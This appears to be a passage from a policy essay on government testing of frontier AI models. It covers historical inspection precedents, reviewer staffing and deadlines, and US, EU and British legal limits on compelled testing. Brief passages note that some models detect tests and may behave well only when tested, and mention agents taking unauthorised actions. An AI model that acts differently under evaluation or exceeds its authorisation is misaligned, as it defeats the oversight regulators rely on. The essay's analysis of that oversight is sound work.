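
Some recommendations in the rejected fifth have been very important. In 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, and four people died. The board soon recommended equipment that stops a train automatically when its driver misses a signal. Most railways did not install it. In 2008 a train driver in Los Angeles went through a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Weeks later, Congress required railways to install the equipment, and they finished in 2020.

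The law does require the Department of Transportation to reply in writing to the board's recommendations within 90 days and to give reasons if it refuses them. It also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide facts from investigators. Airlines and manufacturers lend engineers to investigations. This supports the British committee's plan to separate the people who find dangers from those who give orders, though aviation companies would have good reasons to learn from crashes under any system.

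The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) is a closer precedent for that plan. Congress created it in 1970, in the same law that created OSHA, and put the two in different departments. NIOSH scientists study dangers at work, and they can enter a workplace, take measurements and question staff without the employer's consent. When Westinghouse refused to give NIOSH employees' medical records from a Pennsylvania plant, a federal appeals court ruled in 1980 that the agency had a right to them, as long as the employees had a chance to object. But NIOSH can only recommend limits on dangerous substances, while OSHA sets and enforces the binding ones.

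In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre for silica, a dust that scars the lungs of miners and builders. OSHA, the regulator, knew of this scientific advice but did not adopt the limit until 2016. It also had to show that industry could meet the limit, and to withstand political opposition and lawsuits.

Separating the scientists from the regulator let everyone see what the scientists had recommended and how long the regulator took to respond, but it did not make the regulator act. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so an AI regulator would need a much stricter version of the NTSB's rule, with perhaps three days to answer an urgent finding and a duty to publish its reasons afterwards.

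### Bursting boilers

To prevent boiler explosions on steamboats, the United States first relied on experts with no legal power, then passed a weak law, and later a strong one. Explosions were frequent in the 1820s and 1830s and killed many passengers, but engineers disagreed about the cause. Some thought that a boiler short of water produced an explosive gas. In 1830 the Treasury gave the Franklin Institute, a private scientific society in Philadelphia, money to investigate. Historians often call this the first federal grant for technological research.

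Members of the Franklin Institute built experimental boilers and burst some on purpose. They found no support for the gas theory and showed that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to cause a violent explosion. They also measured how iron weakens as it gets hotter and tested warning devices. Their final report, in 1836, included a draft law, but the institute had no power to enforce its recommendations, so steamboat owners could ignore them.

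Congress passed a law two years later, after the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed more than 100 people, but it ignored most of the draft. The law of 1838 required an inspection of every boiler twice a year, yet explosions continued to kill people. It set no limit on pressure and did not specify how to test a boiler. Local judges appointed the inspectors, who needed no particular training, and the boat's owner paid them $5 per inspection.

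After another series of disasters, Congress passed a much stronger law in 1852. It limited the pressure in boilers and required inspectors to test them every year by pumping in water at more than the working pressure. Engineers and pilots on passenger steamers needed licences, which inspectors could revoke. Nine supervising inspectors, on government salaries, oversaw the system. Deaths from explosions fell sharply over the next few years. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), by the historian John Burke, treats the episode as a turning point in Americans' willingness to let the federal government regulate private business.

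The steamboat inspection law may not explain all of the improvement, because there was no control group. Builders were also learning to make better boilers, and railways were taking some of the passengers. The law did not cover boats that carried only freight, and a boat could become unsafe after passing inspection. In April 1865 an inspector in St. Louis passed the *Sultana*. Two weeks later, after a hurried boiler repair, it exploded while carrying several times the permitted number of people, and more than 1,100 of them died.

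Both laws made inspection compulsory, but the later one added a standard to inspect against and inspectors who knew how to apply it. A British statute that gave the institute access to models but left "safe" undefined would have more in common with the law of 1838, though the institute is already far better at its job than the $5 inspectors were.

### Staff and deadlines

A power to inspect is of little use without staff to carry out inspections, and the three main Western bodies differ greatly in how many people they have for this.

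| | Money | Staff | Can it compel a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year before the autumn 2026 Budget | More than three times CAISI's | No |
| CAISI | About $15 million in 2026 | Less than a third of the British institute's | No |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | 140 earlier in 2026, about 40 of them on AI safety | Yes |

The British figure comes from a column in Mint, which calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists another £120 million for the institute in the autumn Budget, presumably spread over several years. Transformer reports that CAISI's total includes $5 million from a temporary loan on top of its usual $10 million. A bill in the House would raise the usual amount to $20 million, still less than a quarter of the British budget.

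The difference shows in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which, according to Transformer, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that it could not disclose. Money is also not its only problem. In April 2026 the White House removed the former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead it, four days after he started.

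The EU's AI Office could compel developers to hand over the most, but it may struggle to use what it obtains. Christoph notes that the Commission's staff for policing online platforms was larger and already had years of experience in competition cases. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, four times the number who worked on AI safety in 2026.

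Governments can also do more with their budgets by accepting help from developers. According to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic will give the Budget's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million of credits and access. Unlike a Gujarat auditor, the government does not lose its income if a test goes badly. But if its scientists come to depend on free use of the two companies' models, ministers will have one more reason not to upset those companies.

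Staff shortages matter most when a law lets the developer release its model once a deadline has passed, as Josh Gottheimer's bill would. Suppose an agency can review two models at once, and each review takes 30 days. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. If the companies had submitted all three on the same day under a 30-day limit, the agency would have finished reviewing two, and the third would have been released untested. A 30-day extension would give the agency time to test the third, but only if no other model arrived in the meantime.

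The agency would have the same legal power over that third model as over the other two, but no staff free to use it. Developers would soon notice this, and one with doubts about its model could submit it when the testers were busiest. A government that disliked the law could also weaken it without a vote in Congress by leaving posts empty.

Under a 1976 American law, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency stepped in. In 2016 Congress changed the rule so that the agency has to reach a decision first. The EPA has routinely missed the 90-day target since then, and manufacturers complain about the wait. The harm from having too few reviewers now falls on companies instead of the public, which at least gives companies a reason to lobby for more reviewers.

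A deadline can distort a review even when missing it does not trigger automatic approval. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that medicines the US drug regulator approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other medicines. The regulator's staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, tired reviewers approved medicines they would have questioned if they had had another month. An AI law could reduce this pressure by charging developers a fee to fund enough testers.

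### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from Gujarat for AI is probably to have some readings repeated. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an institute's or auditor's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first team which ones. Disagreements would show which testers were careless and which tests were unreliable. Developers would have to keep the tested version available and unchanged, but this is easier than keeping a chimney's emissions constant for ten days.

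Surprise visits are harder to copy for AI. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could turn on their filters for the day. The colleges dealt with that by arriving unannounced. A regulator can also surprise a developer, but some models can detect a test from its questions, even when their developer had no warning. The equivalent of an unannounced visit would be a test that looks like ordinary work, or a check of records from real use.

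Regulators also cannot expect the kind of evidence that supports workplace inspections. Researchers needed more than 800 Californian firms to detect a 9% fall in injuries, even though injuries at those firms were common. With six frontier developers, a trial that inspected three and left three alone would detect only an enormous effect. The worst harms have not happened, so their absence after a new law would prove very little. The Gujarat researchers measured pollution instead of waiting for people to fall ill. An AI regulator could similarly track how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards, or how often agents take unauthorised actions, and see whether the numbers improved after inspections began.

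AI developers also have less reason to fix problems for their own benefit. A Californian employer whose workers are injured less often pays less for insurance and loses fewer days of work. If a stranger uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the victims suffer most of the harm. The 26% saving on injuries may be part of the reason Californian employers fixed problems, and an AI regulator would need penalties to make up for the lack of a similar saving.

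Levine told Congress that state and federal safety officials carry out roughly 100,000 workplace inspections a year and still reach only a small share of employers. Frontier developers release perhaps a few dozen important models a year. Inspecting each one would cost vastly more than inspecting a factory, but a government could afford to inspect them all.

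## What constitutions and jurisdiction allow

Even a government with the resources to test every frontier model needs legal authority to do so when a developer refuses. In the United States, the developer could argue that the test is an illegal search, that it takes property or compels speech, or that the agency lacks the power to order it. The British Parliament could defeat most such arguments with a clear enough statute, but many developers are abroad. In the EU, the main legal question is which body may order a test.

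### What American statutes already permit

Congress has never passed a law on testing frontier models, but older laws partly cover it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys those laws and concludes that a full licensing system would need new legislation.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, comes closer than any other law to granting a power to inspect. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies, and inspect their records and property, to administer the Act. President Biden apparently relied on it in 2023, in Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make developers report their safety-test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. This ended the reporting duty but left section 705 in place, so a president could try to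 impose the duty again as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. The version the memo analysed was due to expire in September 2025.

A court might strike down a new order that required developers to submit every new model. Officials have mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries important to defence, and a standing duty to submit models would be very different. The memo argues that the published objections to Biden's order were weak, but that order required developers to submit reports, not models.

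According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the export controls of June 2026 began with a Commerce Department letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter told the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

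Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible. But the Harvard Law Review points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, and then applied its order to foreigners from everywhere. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that laws about transferring technology had never been used to control who may merely use a model. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so its case produced no ruling. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, did sue over losing access.

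| Existing power | What it might secure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Information, and perhaps inspection | Little precedent for continuing demands |
| Export controls | A licence before foreigners get a model | Generally exempt published software, so little use against open models |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A safety test before a developer sells across the border | Needs an emergency that comes largely from abroad; exempts "informational materials" |
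| Federal Trade Commission Act | Confidential information for studies; settlements that require outside audits | Designed to protect consumers, not to prevent attacks |
| Government contracts | Tests as a condition of federal business | A developer can give up the business |

None of these gives CAISI a clear right to a model. Suppose Congress passes a new law under which the Commerce Department orders a developer to provide a model, including its weights, within ten days for testing.

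### Searches

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho refused to let a workplace inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but it made the warrant easy to get. The inspector could show a judge that his agency had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, even if he had no evidence that the firm had broken a rule.

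A law requiring tests of every model above a certain size would easily meet that standard. The Court's reasoning also matches the ethical case for inspecting developers who are under no suspicion, since that case is stronger when officials cannot single out a company they dislike.

Some businesses get less protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen car parts. The Supreme Court allowed the search because junkyards were "closely regulated". It set three conditions for such searches: the government must have a substantial interest, searches without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

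In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court noted that it had recognised only four industries under this exception: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels. The Buckeye Institute, an advocacy group, reads *Patel* in its *Amicus Brief in Johnson v Smith* (2023) as limiting the exception to businesses that pose a clear and significant risk to public welfare and are already under pervasive regulation. Frontier AI developers may well pose such a risk, but hardly any American law regulates their models.

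The side the brief supported had some success in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), which concerned a Kansas law on animal businesses. A federal appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. According to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the appeals court also revived the claim that Kansas could not make people waive their Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence. Congress therefore could not safely solve the problem by licensing developers and requiring them to accept unlimited searches as a condition of the licence.

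The order in the example resembles a subpoena more than a raid. The hotels in *Patel* won because a manager who refused to show police the guest register could be arrested on the spot. The Court said the city could demand the register if the hotel could have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being penalized for refusing. Ten days' notice and a right to go to court would probably be enough for a developer too, provided that the demand was relevant and not needlessly broad.

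These requirements have practical reasons. Prior authorisation makes officials justify an inspection before they see the model, because a judge who rules afterwards cannot undo a leak. The reviewer has to be neutral because inspectors who want to search will usually believe they have a good reason. Limits on discretion prevent a lawful test of one model from becoming a search of everything the company owns. Philip Pettit's objection to power that someone can use at will supports the same rules.

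A permanent connection to the developer's servers would be much harder to defend than a test. In a brief about a Maine rule that puts electronic trackers on lobster boats, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that *Burger* permits inspections limited in time, place and scope, but not continuous surveillance. An AI regulator that wanted a live feed from a developer would face the same argument.

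Giving institutes legal power over developers would also raise questions about the privacy rights of the developers' customers. Lu (2025) warns in *Compute Monitoring* that oversight through the companies that supply computing power raises serious constitutional concerns if it requires access to users' encrypted data. Testers can mostly avoid this problem before launch, when they write their own prompts. The problem becomes more serious if they want records of real use, which may be the best way to catch a model that behaves well only in tests.

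### Trade secrets and property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this clause. A developer's model weights are a valuable secret, and trade-secret law is usually their only legal protection, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*.

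The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to consider rivals' applications using pesticide data that Monsanto had given it. The Supreme Court held that such use could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised secrecy. Later, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients to the public. One of the two judges in the majority thought disclosure destroyed the whole value of a secret.

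In the example, the testers would see the weights but the public would not, so the developer would keep its secret and most of its value. The danger is that officials might later publish the secret or pass it to a rival. Musser suggests that lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by not promising secrecy. That may be good advice for a law meant to inform the public, but not for an institute that needs developers to be candid. A better law for such an institute would promise secrecy for the weights, reserve the right to publish findings, and let an arbitrator set compensation if something leaks. In *Monsanto* the Court accepted a scheme that sent companies to arbitration before they could claim payment from the government.

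*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) gave developers another argument. California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Court ruled that this was a taking of property even though the farmers lost little money. A developer could argue the same about testers in its data centre, particularly if they worked for a private auditor. But the Court expressly protected ordinary health and safety inspections. It said that searches consistent with the Fourth Amendment are not takings, and that a government can generally require access in return for a licence if the access is related to the risk and proportionate to it.

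If the government kept a copy of the weights for years, that would be harder to describe as an inspection. Testers could avoid most of this argument by working on the developer's machines, which would also ease security experts' worries about theft.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it to challenge laws that require them to publish information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three main tests courts apply to such laws. The default is strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. Under the middle test, rules on commercial speech must directly serve a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The mildest test covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce.

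Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge applied the middle test and refused to block the law, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. He rejected its trade-secret argument for now because the company had described its secrets only in general terms, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

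Judges seem more willing to let governments make companies report facts than opinions. In November 2026 the same appeals court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations, but paused a requirement to report the financial risks they face from climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. In 2024 it blocked a law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. Those assessments were for the state's attorney general, not the public, so keeping reports confidential may not be enough to stop courts from blocking a law of this kind.

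A developer that hands over a model for testing is hardly expressing an opinion, because the testers ask the questions and write the report, and the developer need not agree with it. A duty to write an essay on the model's catastrophic risks would be more open to a free-speech challenge. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that developers publish a redacted copy of their auditor's report might be too, since it would make a company circulate criticism of itself. The government could publish the report instead.

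An order to delay or stop a release also raises the question of whether a model is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software, and lower courts treated his source code as protected expression. The case never reached the Supreme Court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Programmers learn from one another by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way because they are a list of several hundred billion numbers.

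If courts disagreed, a licensing scheme could still survive with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short deadline, a prompt decision by a judge, and a censor who carried the burden of proof. A three-week delay with an appeal to a tribunal that sits within days comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders fall further short, although the bill would let a developer take constitutional claims to court immediately.

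### What Congress has to decide itself

Even a fair order is void if the agency had no power to make it. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned who pays for compulsory monitoring. Federal law let officials put observers on herring boats, and an agency decided that the boats' owners should pay them. Courts had long accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

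If Congress gave officials "access" to models, a developer could argue that the word means only use through a chat window, and a judge would not have to accept the Commerce Department's view that it includes weights. Congress could address this by naming weights in the statute or by expressly letting the agency decide what access each test needs. Congress would also have to grant any power to stop a launch explicitly, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

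Mark and Scher consider these administrative rules the largest obstacle to approving models before release. An agency that spends two years consulting on a test will finish long after the model is obsolete, so Congress would have to let it change its methods faster.

The right to a jury trial may also limit how the government can fine developers. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the financial regulator had fined a hedge-fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. A fine for refusing a safety test may be different, because the Court allowed workplace-safety fines without a jury in 1977 and did not overrule that decision in *Jarkesy*. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the government to sue for the fine in an ordinary court. That would be slow, but the order to provide the model could follow a separate, faster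 process.

Using licensed auditors raises the question of how much power Congress can give private bodies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company calculates much of what the fund needs, but a federal agency makes the final decision. The FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe by that standard where it lets auditors recommend changes and leaves orders to the Secretary of Commerce. A law that let auditors order a model off the market would be much harder to defend in court.

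The auditors' power to demand records is harder to judge. Congress gave a private authority power to investigate and punish cheating in horse racing, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. One appeals court found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional in 2024, but two others sided with the authority. In 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. A cautious drafter would let an auditor ask for records and have an official sign the demand if the developer refused.

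### Why the EU's testers sit inside the Commission

European judges have been wary of delegation since 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme for imported scrap metal and charge steelmakers for it. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria. The High Authority could not delegate wide discretion to make policy, because the treaties had given it that responsibility.

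This rule, known as the Meroni doctrine, threatened to confine EU agencies to giving advice. The court relaxed it in 2014. EU law had let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (a way of betting that a share will fall) during a threat to financial markets. Britain, then a member state, argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The court upheld the power because the law specified when the agency could act, what it had to consider and whom it had to consult, and because any ban would lapse after three months unless renewed.

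A separate EU agency for AI could therefore run tests and establish facts. It could probably also suspend a model for a few weeks if test results met criteria set by legislators. But it would have a weak legal basis for deciding itself how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept. The AI Act's test for withdrawal, "necessary and appropriate", leaves much to judgement.

Putting the AI Office inside the Commission avoids this difficulty, because the treaties give the Commission executive powers of its own and the European Parliament can dismiss it. It also avoids relying on 27 national regulators. Christoph notes that national authorities have enforced the EU's data-protection law slowly and inconsistently, partly because they lack resources.

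The EU could have split the work instead, as it does for many medicines. The European Medicines Agency's scientists assess a drug and the Commission formally approves it. That satisfies *Meroni*, although the Commission nearly always follows the scientists' advice. A British regulator that adopted whatever the institute recommended would be in much the same position.

### What a British statute could do

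British ministers can hire testers and write to developers without a special law, but they need one to compel an answer. The principle goes back to *Entick v. Carrington* (1765). The king's messengers had broken into the house of a writer, John Entick, and taken his papers on a minister's warrant. The minister argued that the state needed this power. The court replied that necessity did not create it, and that a lawful power to take papers would be found in a statute or earlier cases.

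British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with human rights, including a company's rights to its property and the privacy of its premises, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. Those rights also allow interference that is lawful and proportionate. If an Act gave a safety institute power over developers, a developer would therefore have a better chance of showing that officials had misused the Act than of defeating it. The Act should let developers challenge such misuse before a judge.

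The statute would also have to indicate that it applies to developers abroad. At a meeting in London in 2017, the Serious Fraud Office gave an executive of KBR, an American engineering company, a demand for documents held in the United States. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the demand had no legal force against the American company. Courts presume that a law applies only within the United Kingdom unless Parliament indicates otherwise, and Parliament had not done so in the law behind this demand.

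The British Parliament can pass laws that apply to companies abroad, but it cannot make a Californian court collect a fine, and American courts traditionally do not enforce other countries' penalties. The Online Safety Act, for example, covers foreign websites with enough British users. In October 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court and did not intend to pay.

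Frontier developers have more to lose than a message board. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, but the main thing they stand to lose is their British customers. A court could forbid sales and order British payment or internet companies to stop dealing with a developer, as courts can under the Online Safety Act. This would deprive British customers of a useful product, so it works best as a threat. The threat is weak against a developer that earns little in Britain, and it hardly works at all against one that has published its weights.

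Britain could use the same bargaining position to require tests of models that a developer does not sell there, such as Mythos 5.1 when it was available only to American organisations. Parliament could make testing of all a company's frontier models a condition of selling any of them to British customers. That would address the complaint that a model kept in California can still endanger British patients. But it would look like an attempt to supervise American laboratories from London, and Washington would probably object much more strongly than to tests of products sold in Britain.

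### When the home government says no

If a British statute required an American developer to give the institute a model, and a US order like the June letter to Anthropic forbade it, the developer would probably obey the US order and accept a British fine, because a serious breach of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid people in Britain to hand commercial documents to a foreign authority. Parliament created this power largely in response to American competition cases, so Britain could hardly call the tactic illegitimate if the United States used it to protect model weights.

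An order to Apple shows how such a conflict can develop. In early 2025 the British government secretly told the company to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups. Apple instead stopped offering its strongest encryption to British users. American officials objected, and that August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had backed down. By October newspapers were reporting that Britain had issued a narrower order, limited to British users.

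A testing law could prepare for this by giving a developer a defence against the fine if a foreign law really prohibited it from sharing its model, because it is unfair to punish a company for obeying the law where it is based. But the developer still could not sell the model in Britain until somebody had tested it. The institute could accept a test on the developer's American servers, or send its test to CAISI for American staff to run. British officials would then have to trust results they had not seen produced, which is worse than testing the model themselves but better than having no results.

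The defence should cover only legal prohibitions. The White House's reported request of September 2026 would not have excused OpenAI or Anthropic from a British fine. The US government would have had to issue a formal order, and the developers could then have asked an American judge whether the government had the power to issue it.
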